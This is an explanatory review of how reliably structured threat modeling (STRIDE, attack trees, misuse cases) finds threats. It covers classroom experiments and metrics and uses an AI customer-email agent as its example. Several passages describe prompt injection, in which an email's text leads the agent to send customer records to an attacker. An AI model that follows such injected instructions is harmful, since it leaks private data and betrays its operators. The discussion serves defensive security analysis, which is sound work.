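# How reliably structured threat modeling finds threats in systems with AI agents

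## How threat modeling works and what would make it reliable

Threat modeling means examining a description of a system to list the ways someone or something could harm it, usually before anyone builds or deploys it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement by fifteen practitioners and researchers, organises the work around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that secure software guidelines from Microsoft, the US standards institute NIST and the security organisation OWASP all include threat modeling. The thirteen security specialists interviewed for the study all thought it important but disagreed on what the term covers.

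Microsoft wrote down its first threat modeling method in 1999, and its early sessions relied on brainstorming. Shostack, who was then responsible for threat modeling in the company's development process, reports in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that brainstorming had problems with completeness and repeatability even when experts did it. Structured methods are meant to fix both problems, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto likewise gives thoroughness and reproducibility as the reasons for a systematic approach. A thorough analysis finds most of the threats that exist, and a reproducible one would come out much the same if another analyst did it. A method could achieve either without the other.

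### Drawing the system

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a language model that plans and takes actions through tools, to handle its customer email. The agent reads each incoming message, queries a database of customer records and sends a reply without an employee reviewing it first.

Most structured methods start from a data flow diagram, a drawing with four kinds of element. An external entity is anything outside the team's control, such as a person or another company's system. A process is running code, a data store holds data at rest, and a data flow is an arrow showing information moving between the other elements. A diagram of the email assistant has seven elements: the customer (external entity), the assistant (process), the customer database (data store) and four data flows, which carry the incoming email, the query, the returned records and the reply.

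Microsoft's teams draw dotted lines, called trust boundaries, where data or requests pass between parts of the system that they trust to different degrees. One line runs between the customer and the company. The incoming email and the reply cross it, while the query and the returned records stay inside the company.

The analyst also writes down assumptions at this point, and later uses them to decide which threats are real. Suppose the analyst assumes that outsiders cannot reach the company's internal network, email arrives over an encrypted connection, some replies leave unencrypted, and the assistant keeps no log of its queries.

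A diagram with only seven elements is coarse. Shostack says a typical diagram at Microsoft has between 10 and 150. For systems with agents, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* recommends mapping how the system assembles the model's prompt, where it reads memory, which tools it calls and where a human must approve an action. Each of these would add elements to the diagram, and therefore more threats to consider. Later steps don't make up for parts left out of the diagram, and Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* warns that a team that fails to account for every part risks deploying a vulnerable system.

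The diagram would look the same if an ordinary program replaced the email assistant, but that program would treat the text of an email as data, whereas a language model may follow instructions in it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, content from strangers and a way to send data out, and the email assistant combines all three. As Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains, an agent can also behave differently when given the same input twice, and its tools and memory let one failure spread to other components.

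### STRIDE in four steps

STRIDE is a method for finding threats, named after the initials of its six categories of threat. Shostack's *stride chart* (2007) pairs each category with the security property it violates.

| Category | Property violated | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something else |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying having performed an action |
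| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone without authorisation to see it |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying users a service or degrading it |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without permission |

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) divides the analysis into four steps: model the system, map its elements to threat categories, elicit the threats and document them. The modeling step is complete once the analyst has drawn the diagram and stated the assumptions.

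Mapping is a matter of looking things up. Each kind of element has a fixed set of categories that the analyst must consider.

| Kind of element | In the email assistant | Categories to consider | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Customer | S, R | 2 |
| Process | Assistant | S, T, R, I, D, E | 6 |
| Data store | Customer database | T, I, D | 3 |
| Data flow | Incoming email, query, returned records, reply | T, I, D | 12 |

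That makes 23 pairs of element and category. Two analysts who start from the same diagram will list the same 23, so this step is repeatable.

An empty cell in the table is weak evidence that no threat exists there. Shostack writes that the table derives from an unpublished analysis of flaws recorded in CVE, the public register of vulnerabilities, and by Microsoft's security response centre. He does not claim that it is universally valid, since it concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates, and he suggests that other organisations might extend or replace it. For example, the table has no entry for information disclosure at an external entity, although that pair would describe some privacy problems well. Repudiation also applies to data stores that serve as logs, because an attacker may delete the evidence. Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman, which reproduce a 2014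 version of the table, have a question mark in the cell for repudiation and data stores.

Eliciting the threats takes judgement, because the analyst must decide which of the 23 pairs stand for something that could happen. A Microsoft reference book supplies twelve trees of template threats, and for each pair the analyst goes through the relevant tree, asking whether each template applies. The trees can be large. Scandariato and his co-authors counted up to 16 end points for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.

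A stranger could spoof the customer by writing from a forged address and asking for someone else's details. Analysts can rule out tampering with the query, because an outsider would need access to the internal network, which the assumptions exclude. They rule out many pairs of element and threat type this way. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* derives at least 18 threats from one tiny diagram and describes many or most of them as not meaningful. Analysts also shorten the work by treating similar elements as one and describing a shared threat only once, a method called reduction.

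Elevation of privilege on the assistant is harder. The threat here is prompt injection, in which someone places text in an agent's input and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The sender's address may be genuine and the message unaltered, so neither spoofing nor tampering describes the attack, but it gives a stranger the assistant's access to the database. STRIDE leads the analyst to the right pair, but someone has to know that language models behave this way to fill it in, and the template trees date from long before the attack had a name. STRIDE also doesn't prompt the analyst to ask whether the assistant itself could be the threat source, with no stranger involved.

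Documentation is the last step, and STRIDE prescribes no format for it. In the study by Scandariato and his co-authors, the students wrote misuse cases, which are structured descriptions of how an attacker would abuse the system. These included a section on how to prevent or detect the abuse. For the forged address, that section might require the assistant to ask for a customer number before it discloses anything.

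### Attack trees

An attack tree works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to its causes. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, introduced the technique to a wide readership with the example of a safe. The attacker's goal is the root, and the branches below it are ways of reaching the goal. Under an OR node the branches are alternatives, any one of which is enough. Under an AND node they are steps that the attacker must all complete. A small tree for the email assistant, with invented costs to the attacker, could look like this:

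- **Customer records leave the company (OR)**
  - Bribe an employee to copy them: $20,000
  - Steal a backup of the database: $5,000
  - Get the assistant to send them (AND)
    - Write an email whose text the assistant follows as an instruction: $500
    - Have it send the records to an address that the attacker reads: $10

An AND node costs the sum of its branches, so the route through the assistant costs $500 + $10 = $510. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, so the root also costs $510. Suppose the company installs a filter, outside the model, that lets a record go only to the address on file for that customer. If the filter works, the attacker can no longer complete the $10 step. An AND node requires all of its branches, so the route through the assistant becomes impossible, and the cheapest way to get the records is then the stolen backup at $5,000.

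An analyst who had never heard of prompt injection would have arrived at $5,000 from the start, and the arithmetic would have looked correct. Schneier advises thinking of every attack one can, passing the tree to someone else for additions and repeating, possibly over several months. He concedes that one may still forget an attack. Shostack (2014) writes in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of his textbook, that nobody can know when a tree is complete, because nobody can know how many nodes a branch should have. For example, drawing a tree for a safe may not lead someone to think of pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer.

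The choice of root matters as much. The tree above concerns records leaving the company, so however carefully an analyst extends it, it will never include a flood of messages that stops the assistant from answering. An analyst using STRIDE would find that threat in the routine check for denial of service. The chapter therefore suggests using STRIDE to check a tree for gaps. It also notes that published trees follow no common convention for AND, OR or the order of steps, so two readers can interpret the same tree as describing different attacks.

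### Four measures

Companies can check whether a team followed the procedure. Shostack wrote in 2008 that Microsoft's checks included whether the final diagram matched the code and whether the team had gone through the threat categories for each element. He thought researchers still had to work out what to measure to tell whether the analysis had met its goals.

Researchers have mostly used four measures, which the email assistant can illustrate. Suppose experts agree on ten threats as the correct answer, and two analysts then examine the system independently.

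| Part | Category | Threat | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Spoofing | A stranger uses a forged address to get a customer's details | found | found |
| Customer | Repudiation | A customer denies having sent a request | missed | found |
| Assistant | Spoofing | A fraudster writes to customers in the assistant's name | found | missed |
| Assistant | Repudiation | No log shows which queries the assistant ran | missed | found |
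| Assistant | Denial of service | A flood of long emails stops it from answering | found | found |
| Assistant | Elevation of privilege | Prompt injection gives a stranger its access to the database | missed | missed |
| Database | Tampering | An employee alters records | found | found |
| Database | Information disclosure | A thief copies a backup | found | found |
| Database | Denial of service | One very broad query ties up the database | missed | missed |
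| Reply | Information disclosure | Someone reads an unencrypted reply on its way | found | found |

Analyst A also reported two threats that require access to the internal network. The experts rejected both.

**Precision** is the share of reported threats that the experts judge correct. Analyst A reported eight threats, and six were correct, so A's precision is 6 ÷ 8 = 75%.

**Recall** is the share of the threats on the experts' list that the analyst found. For Analyst A, 6 ÷ 10 = 60%.

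**Analyst agreement** is the degree to which people who independently analyse the same system report the same threats or rate threats the same way. Researchers commonly calculate agreement on reported threats by dividing the number both analysts reported by the number at least one reported. If Analyst A reports eight threats, Analyst B reports seven, and five are the same, agreement is 5 ÷ (8 + 7 − 5) = 50%. With more than two analysts, researchers average the figure over all pairs.

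**Coverage** is the share of the threats, or threat categories, in a published catalogue that a method brings up for a given system. If an analysis brings up four of the ten risks in OWASP's list for applications built on language models, its coverage of that list is 40%.

The agreement formula is well established in usability testing, where specialists search an interface for an unknown number of problems. Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, explains why the share of all problems that each person found is a poor substitute. The true total is unknown, so researchers use the number of problems that anyone found instead, and a person working alone then always scores 100%. Across 33 results that Sauro collected, the median agreement between two evaluators was 27%, rising to 59% in studies where all evaluators watched the same test sessions. *The evaluator effect*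 (2003), a review of eleven studies, found average agreement from 5% to 65%, with disagreement among experienced evaluators as well as novices. Agreement in threat modeling might be higher or lower, but these figures suggest that a shared procedure and professional training are not enough to make people find the same problems.

A good score on one measure implies little about the others. Suppose both analysts had reported only the five threats they have in common. Their agreement and precision would both be 100%, but each would have missed half the list, including prompt injection. This could easily happen to two people who learned from the same textbook. If instead Analyst A found five of the ten threats and Analyst B found the other five, their agreement would be zero and each would have a recall of 50%, but together they would have found everything. When agreement is low, it is unwise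 to rely on a single analyst, and a second may find threats the first missed.

Precision and recall also trade off against each other. Reporting all 23 pairs from the mapping step without thinking about any of them gives 100% recall but 43% precision (10 ÷ 23), while reporting only the forged address gives 100% precision but 10% recall.

Coverage has a different weakness, because the catalogue was not written for this particular system. Some entries will not apply to it, and a threat that arises from the way this company connected its assistant to its database may not be in any catalogue. High coverage means that the method finds the kinds of threat listed in the catalogue.

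### What the reference list leaves out

Researchers measure recall and precision against a reference list, the set of threats they treat as the correct answer. The list provides the total number of threats for recall and the standard of correctness for precision. Without it, researchers can count threats and compare analysts but cannot tell how much all the analysts missed.

The ten-threat list above omits the threat of an employee changing the assistant's standing instructions, which would be tampering with a process. A third analyst who reported this threat and everything Analyst B did would still have a recall of 7 ÷ 10. If the scorers kept strictly to the list, this analyst's precision would be 7 ÷ 8 = 88%, compared with Analyst B's 100%, so the better analysis would get the lower score. If the experts had also overlooked prompt injection, Analyst A's recall would have risen from 60%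 to 6 ÷ 9 = 67% with no change in the analyst's work. Recall against a list doesn't measure whether analysts find threats missing from the list, and those are likely to be the unfamiliar ones.

Scandariato and colleagues made such a list for a newspaper publishing platform that their students were analysing. Two of the researchers met and decided which threats in the STRIDE template trees applied to the platform. To count as correct, a student's threat had to match an end point of one of those trees, fit the assumptions and be realistic. A realistic threat with no place in the trees would therefore have counted as an error. The two researchers then scored the reports separately and differed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. This is good evidence that they scored consistently, but they were working from the same catalogue and would have shared its omissions.

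The size of the list also depended on what counted as one threat. Counting each applicable threat once for every element in a team's diagram gave an average of 214 threats. Because the teams had used reduction, however, the authors instead counted each applicable end point once, which gave about 60 per team. They calculated an average recall of 0.36 against this shorter list. Any recall figure for threat modeling depends on a similar choice.

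Matching threats is similarly difficult. Someone has to decide whether "attacker obtains customer data by email" and "prompt injection leads to disclosure" are one threat or two, and recall and agreement both depend on that decision. In the usability literature, Sauro found only one study that defined when two descriptions referred to the same problem.

Some researchers doubt that a complete list of threats can exist. *The Danger Within* (2024), which tests a method for finding insider threats, acknowledges that no evaluation can show that a method has found every threat, since some may be unknown to everybody. It evaluates whether the method's suggestions are relevant, which is closer to measuring precision than recall. Practitioners face the same problem when they have to decide when to stop looking for threats. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) cites earlier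 research on the poor reproducibility of threat analysis and the lack of any definition of when it is done.

Testing threat modeling on a system whose faults are already known is one way to depend less on expert opinion. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) argue that experts miss threats, disagree with one another and work at different levels of detail. They use two deliberately insecure applications, one with 7 known vulnerabilities and the other with 63, and calculate the share of these for which the analysis contains a related threat. They call this share coverage, but it behaves like recall because the denominator is a list of faults in the system being analysed. Those faults certainly exist, which is an advantage over a list of expert opinions, but an expert still has to judge whether a threat and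 a vulnerability match. The score also leaves out false positives because, they say, the number of valid threats to a system has no upper limit. It therefore doesn't change when an analysis adds a serious threat unrelated to the known vulnerabilities, or forty far-fetched ones.

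## Classroom experiments on how much STRIDE finds

Microsoft used STRIDE on all its products but published no figures on how well it worked. Scandariato and colleagues describe their study as the first to measure how much effort the method takes and how much it finds. They ran the study over three years in a master's course at KU Leuven in Belgium, with 57 final-year computer science students.

### Ten teams and a newspaper platform

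In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams of three to five analysed the newspaper publishing platform. They had about 50 pages of documentation, including 30 use cases. Each team chose to analyse the whole platform or the part that matters to certain users, such as journalists and managers. The researchers fixed the main assumptions in advance, namely that the platform had no authentication or authorisation, kept no logs and sent everything unencrypted. The students attended three lectures of two and a half hours and a four-hour supervised session, then had about ten days to finish at home. Most practitioners at Microsoft, by comparison, had at most two hours of training.

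The researchers drew the reference list from template trees that the students also had and were told to use. A team could therefore have found every threat on the list by checking each end point in the trees. Recall here measures how thoroughly the teams worked through a catalogue they already had, which is easier than thinking of a threat that nobody has written down.

On average, a team found 21.1 of the threats on the list, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 wrong ones. The researchers had set 80% as the mark for both precision and recall. Average precision was 0.81, slightly above the mark but not by a statistically significant margin, and average recall was 0.36, less than half the mark.

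The averages hide large differences between teams. The percentages below follow from the published counts.

| Team | Elements in diagram | Correct | Missed | Wrong | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 53 | 2 | 15 | 96% | 78% |
| 6 | 10 | 38 | 22 | 5 | 63% | 88% |
| 4 | 23 | 22 | 38 | 6 | 37% | 79% |
| 1 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 3 | 29% | 86% |
| 8 | 13 | 16 | 44 | 1 | 27% | 94% |
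| 3 | 26 | 15 | 45 | 4 | 25% | 79% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 2 | 25% | 88% |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 47 | 2 | 22% | 87% |
| 7 | 23 | 13 | 48 | 4 | 21% | 76% |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 52 | 7 | 13% | 53% |

Teams 9 and 6 raise the average recall, and the other eight found 25% of the list on average. Team 9 reported more wrong threats than any other team, but its precision was close to average because it also reported far more correct ones. Team 10 had the lowest recall and precision. Team 9 had the smallest diagram, but this didn't make its task much easier because the length of the list hardly depended on the diagram. Across all ten teams, the researchers found no correlation between diagram size and the number of correct threats.

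Teams that spent longer did not find more threats either, although with only ten teams, a moderate effect of time could easily have gone unnoticed. The teams reported spending 25.1 person-hours on average, about half of it finding threats and half writing them up. They found 1.8 correct threats per person-hour spent finding them, or 0.9 per person-hour including the writing.

In the third year, 16 students in four teams first added authentication and authorisation to the platform and then analysed it. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, up from 14, and they spent 74 hours, up from 25. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour, with an average precision of 0.76. Average recall was 0.31, about the same as before despite the larger diagrams and extra time. Four teams are too few for statistical conclusions, and only one of the two experts scored the reports.

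### What the students missed, and whether they knew

The researchers looked for a pattern in the threats that teams missed in information disclosure and denial of service, the two categories with the most omissions. They found no particular threat that teams kept missing. They had the impression that the number of applicable threats had overwhelmed the students. In denial of service, which has the largest tree, teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found.

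Wrong threats were most common in repudiation, where teams reported about as many wrong threats as correct ones. Many descriptions were too vague to show how the attack would work. Other errors came from misreading the assumptions. For example, teams reported attacks on logs that the platform did not keep.

The students rated drawing the diagram and mapping it to threat categories as easy, and eliciting and documenting the threats as of normal difficulty. The researchers concluded that the students did not realise how much they had missed, and conversations at the final exams supported this. The evidence is indirect because the questionnaire asked about difficulty, not completeness. The researchers recommend that later studies ask about completeness directly.

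Teams that rated elicitation as harder tended to find more correct threats (a correlation of 0.81). Scandariato and his co-authors suggest that awareness of the difficulty may lead to better results. Thoroughness could also explain the ratings, since teams that checked every end point would have found the task harder. Either way, an analysis that felt easy is more likely to have large gaps.

Every team used STRIDE, so these results don't show whether the students would have done worse without it. The third year allows a rough comparison, because the researchers asked the four teams before the analysis to specify how the platform should authenticate and authorise its users. All four neglected authentication and assumed that some form of it existed. After using STRIDE, teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, session timeouts and a way for the platform to authenticate itself to its customers.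 By then they had also spent longer with the system, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The researchers treat these observations as preliminary.

### What several teams would find together

If one team finds 36% of the list, how much a second or a fifth team would add depends on whether the teams find the same threats. Scandariato and colleagues do not report the overlap between teams, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

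If each team had a 0.36 probability of finding each threat, independently of other teams and threats, two teams would both find a given threat with probability 0.36² = 0.13, and at least one of them would find it with probability 1 − 0.64² = 0.59. Their agreement would be 0.13 ÷ 0.59 = 22%. Five teams would together find 1 − 0.64⁵ = 89% of the list.

The teams probably did not find threats independently, however. The students attended the same lectures, studied the same worked example and used the same trees. Some threats are also easier to think of than others. Suppose half the threats are easy and half are hard, and each team finds each easy threat with probability 0.62 and each hard one with probability 0.10. Average recall is still 0.36, but the other results change.

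| Supposition | Agreement between two teams | Found by two teams | Found by five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All threats equally hard to find | 22% | 59% | 89% |
| Half easy, half hard | 38% | 52% | 70% |
| Every team finds the same 36% | 100% | 36% | 36% |

In the middle row, five teams find nearly all the easy threats but only 41% of the hard ones. The researchers saw no threat that teams kept forgetting. This is evidence against the bottom row, at least for the two categories they examined, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two rows. Anyone with the original reports could settle the question by listing the threats each team found.

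The calculation also assumes that the teams were equally capable, but they weren't. Five teams that each found 25%, like the typical team in Leuven, would together find 76% even if their findings were independent. Any group that included Team 9 would find at least 96%. One very thorough team could matter more to a company than several ordinary ones, but nothing the researchers measured in advance would have identified Team 9.

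### Checking elements or interactions

STRIDE has two versions. In STRIDE per element, the version described so far, the analyst considers each part of the diagram separately. In STRIDE per interaction, the analyst considers two connected parts and the data flow between them. For the email assistant, "the customer sends an email to the assistant" would be one interaction. The analyst uses a larger lookup table to find the threat categories to consider for it. Shostack's textbook presents the per-element version as the simpler one for beginners and states that both versions lead to the same number of threats.

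Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested two versions of STRIDE with 110 master's students in software engineering. They assigned 14 teams to STRIDE per element and 13 to STRIDE per interaction. All the teams analysed a home monitoring system in which sensors send data to a gateway, which passes it to a cloud service. The students had worked on this system throughout their course and received four hours of training before a four-hour supervised session.

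The per-element teams found 14.3 correct threats on average and the per-interaction teams 11.6. Average recall was 0.62 for the per-element teams and 0.49 for the per-interaction teams, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Precision averaged 0.60 in both groups. The per-element teams found 4.35 correct threats per hour and the per-interaction teams 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

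The difference in recall is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers tested three outcomes, and the result would not be significant under a strict correction for this, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The per-interaction teams also drew slightly larger diagrams, and each team's reference list depended on its own diagram. Tuma and Scandariato suggest that this may explain the difference, or that the more complicated documentation of the per-interaction version may.

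The average precision of 0.60 also needs qualification. The per-element teams reported 14.2 wrong threats on average, almost as many as correct ones, so about half of all the threats they reported were wrong. The average over teams can still be 0.60 if a few teams reported many of the wrong threats. The scoring also ignored duplicates, which made up about 30% of everything the students reported and which a company would have to spend time sorting out. Some duplicates came from teams filling in every cell of the lookup table even when they had no new threat to add.

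In both groups, the students concentrated on the edges of the system and did best with data flows that cross a trust boundary. They mostly found well-known threats such as phishing, database injection and stolen credentials. Most teams identified more correct threats from outsiders than from insiders, and the insider threats they reported were very often unrealistic. This is discouraging for finding threats that originate in an AI agent, since the agent usually sits inside the trust boundary.

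These students judged their own work better than the Leuven students seem to have done. Most estimated, accurately, that 50% to 75% of their threats were correct. They were slightly less sure about completeness, and 47.7% gave an estimate in line with the overall recall of about 0.5.

The per-element teams had higher recall than the Leuven teams but found fewer threats. They found 14.3 on a list of about 23, while the Leuven teams found 21.1 on a list of about 60. Tuma and Scandariato warn against a direct comparison because the two studies used different versions of STRIDE per element. The scoring also differed. In *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, the doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, Tuma (2021) reports having built the reference lists and scored the reports, whereas most of the Leuven reports had two scorers.

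### The replication

Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison in Amsterdam in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* and did not find the earlier advantage for STRIDE per element. They had 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analyse the same home monitoring system, with 12 teams using STRIDE per element and 10 using STRIDE per interaction. The per-interaction teams had slightly higher precision (0.43 against 0.40) and found more correct threats per hour (3.57 against 2.5), but neither difference was statistically significant.

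Mbaka and Tuma also ran an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. The test checks whether two averages are close enough to treat as the same, which they defined as within half a threat per hour and within five percentage points of precision. The results did not show equivalence either. There were too few teams, and their results varied too much, to determine whether one version is better. Mbaka and Tuma suggest that the experiment contradicts the view that STRIDE per interaction is a method for experts, but a difference that may be due to chance is weak evidence for this.

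They did not count missed threats, so the replication has no recall figure and cannot check the one significant result of the original experiment.

As in Leuven, teams varied a great deal, finding between 0 and 10 correct threats each. One team reported 70 threats, of which 7 were correct, and another reported 40, of which 10 were correct. The low precision reflects incomplete reports as well as poor judgement. The scoring counted a threat as wrong if the team had not described it properly, even when the team had matched the right category to the right element, and at least one team in each group had listed many categories without the necessary explanation.

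The students in Amsterdam also had harder conditions. They worked in pairs instead of groups of four, had about two hours instead of four, and learned about the method and the system largely from videos released the day before. Any of these differences could explain why precision was 0.60 in the original experiment and about 0.40 in Amsterdam.

The productivity figures are not directly comparable because the Leuven teams added up their members' hours, while the other two experiments timed each team as a whole. The table converts everything to person-hours by dividing by the usual team size.

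| Experiment | Version | Teams | Correct threats per person-hour | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | Element | 10 | 1.8 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | Element | 4 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Element | 14 | about 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | Interaction | 13 | about 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
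| Mbaka and Tuma | Element | 12 | about 1.3 | 0.40 | not measured |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Interaction | 10 | about 1.8 | 0.43 | not measured |

On this basis, the students found between 0.5 and 2 correct threats per hour of work in every experiment, and it made little difference which of the two versions of STRIDE they used.

### Diagrams and assumptions as causes of disagreement

Teams in these experiments drew their own diagrams, which could have caused some of the variation. In *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, Tuma and Mbaka (2022) planned later experiments that would give every participant the same diagram, making the threats easier to compare. A shared diagram may not improve judgement, though. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats* (Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 98 students in two countries had to tell real threats from fabricated ones.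 When students had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which components exchange messages, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they did.

Analysts with identical diagrams can disagree because they assume different things about the system. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) collected 640 written assumptions from 91 master's students and 5 experts. Each participant worked alone for up to two and a half hours on the same diagram of a commercial service that generates and delivers invoices and payslips. The exercise left out two STRIDE categories, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

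The students used 58% of their assumptions to rule threats out, and the experts used 74% of theirs this way. For example, one participant assumed that encryption keys were stored safely, which rules out every threat that begins with a stolen key. The students used another 24% of their assumptions to explain why a threat applied and 16% to explain its priority. Participants stated how an assumption affected the analysis in only about 30% of all cases, and the researchers had to work out the rest from context.

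An analyst who assumes that the email assistant treats the text of an email purely as data will leave prompt injection out of the analysis. If the analyst doesn't write down that assumption, a reviewer cannot tell whether the analyst rejected the threat or never thought of it.

Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 6.5% of the students' assumptions implausible, and about a quarter of the students made at least one such assumption. One student wrote that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although they reveal who has received and read a document. The researchers marked an assumption implausible only when it clearly was, so the true share may be higher. They recommend recording which threats each assumption excludes, so that the team can reconsider those threats if the assumption turns out false.

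Differing assumptions are a plausible cause of disagreement between analysts, but the study did not measure how much the participants' threats overlapped or how much of any difference came from their assumptions. Assumptions also cannot explain most of the spread in recall in Leuven, which ran from 13% to 96%, because the teams there started from the same assumptions and only two added any. Differences in thoroughness are a more likely explanation. Assumptions probably matter more in ordinary practice, where analysts are not given a standard set.

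Assumptions about the system can also affect the reference list. In the pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, 41 students judged lists of threats, half of them fabricated. In one fabricated threat, an attacker without an account submits code to a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing software. This was considered unrealistic because owners can set rules to block such changes, but it is unrealistic only if the owner has set them.

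### Students and single systems

These participants were students, so the results may not apply to professionals. In Tuma and Scandariato's experiment, 63% had worked in software development, but 81% rated their own security expertise as limited or very insufficient. Scandariato and colleagues defend using students by arguing that they have performed about as well as professionals at selecting requirements and estimating lead times, and that students working on a project are better subjects than students in a classroom exercise. The comparison with professionals is only modest support, because neither task involves working out how someone might attack a system.

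A better reason to take the Leuven recall figure seriously is that every threat on the researchers' list was in the students' own materials. Finding more of them therefore took patience more than experience, and professionals with little time may lack patience too. Experience should help more with precision, because recognizing an unrealistic threat takes some knowledge of real attacks. Mbaka and Tuma cite a study of 25 practitioners that used a different method and reported very high accuracy.

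Tuma and Mbaka observe that experts spread their attention more evenly across the STRIDE categories, while non-experts report many threats of tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. The per-element table assigns those three categories to both data stores and data flows, so non-experts may be following the table.

Each experiment also used a single system. Scandariato and his co-authors say that they had too few teams to divide between several systems, and that their diagrams were similar in size to those practitioners analyse. They added the third year partly to see whether the results would hold for a system with more security built in. Recall was similar, but the system was still the same newspaper platform. Van Landuyt and Joosen acknowledge that their findings may be specific to one application, but point out that the application came from a project with industry.

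Taken together, the experiments measured recall on two systems, both conventional software. Neither had a component that might follow instructions hidden in its input.

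## Experiments comparing attack trees with other methods

The classroom experiments did not compare STRIDE with other methods. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) notes that only a few studies have compared attack trees directly with other threat models. The main experiments measure relative yield, the number of threats people report with one method compared with another. They don't measure recall, which would require a reference list of threats.

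### Attack trees and misuse cases

Misuse cases served to document threats in Leuven, but analysts also use them to find threats. The analyst takes each function the system offers users and thinks of ways to abuse it. For the email assistant, the function "answer a question about an account" might suggest the misuse "ask about someone else's account". Scandariato and colleagues describe both misuse cases and attack trees as relying on brainstorming by security experts, whereas STRIDE supplies a checklist.

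*Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification* (Opdahl and Sindre, 2009) tested the two techniques with 63 students. According to Labunets's doctoral thesis, *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), the students had ten minutes of training in each technique and 30 minutes to find threats. They handed in diagrams, with brief explanations where necessary. The students tended to find more threats with attack trees, but did not prefer either technique. Scandariato and his co-authors point out that the experiment did not assess whether the threats were correct or relevant.

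If no one checks whether the reported threats are correct, a higher count may not mean a better analysis. Suppose people report 12 threats with attack trees, of which 6 are correct, and 9 with misuse cases, of which 8 are correct. Misuse cases did better in this example, despite the lower count.

The notation can also affect the count, because an attack tree divides an attack into steps, and a scorer who counts each step as a threat will credit attack trees with more threats. Time may also matter, because in half an hour participants can write down what comes to mind first but can't work through a system as the Leuven teams could in ten days. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* summarises the research as showing that attack trees allow better analysis than misuse cases, but a count of unchecked threats is not enough to support that claim.

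Karpati and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, repeated the comparison with practitioners at their workplace. The practitioners received material about the two example systems four days in advance and a 90-minute introduction, then worked for about two hours. Like the students, they tended to find more threats with attack trees, and Karpati and colleagues present this as confirming the student result. However, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, the difference was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the advantage extends to practitioners.

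The practitioners also tended to find more threats associated with early stages of development with misuse cases than with attack trees, a result that Karpati and colleagues describe as new. For the email assistant, an early threat might concern the decision to let it discuss accounts at all, and a later one might concern how the database handles a very broad query. If this difference is real, a team could gain more from using both techniques than from choosing the one that finds more threats. *Combining Misuse Cases with Attack Trees and Security Activity Models* proposes using misuse case diagrams for the overview and an attack tree for the details of each threat.

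Scandariato and his co-authors summarise two other experiments by Karpati and colleagues, which compared misuse cases with related notations. In one, 75 students used either misuse cases or mal-activity diagrams, which model social engineering in business processes. The students found mal-activity diagrams easier to use, but the researchers found no other significant difference. In the other, 33 students tried misuse case maps, which add the system's architecture to misuse cases. The maps were harder to learn and did not help students find more threats, but they did help them identify significantly more mitigations.

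Checking the threats can considerably change the measured difference between two methods. *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) compares an extended data flow diagram for internet-connected devices with the ordinary kind. After the researchers removed duplicates and out-of-scope scenarios, the extended diagram had an average of 69 attack scenarios and the ordinary one 45, a difference of 53%. When they counted only relevant scenarios, the averages were 50 and 27, a difference of 83% (p = 0.001). The standard deviations were 21 and 11, so results varied widely even among people using the same diagram. A similar check could have increased, reduced or reversed the difference that Opdahl and Sindre found.

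### Diagrams and tables

Labunets, Massacci and Paci studied whether analysts find more threats when they draw them or when they write them in tables. The drawings were CORAS diagrams, which show assets, threats and security measures. These are not attack trees, so the results bear on the value of drawing, not on attack trees specifically. Industry experts rated the quality of the threats on a four-point scale from "unclear" to "valuable".

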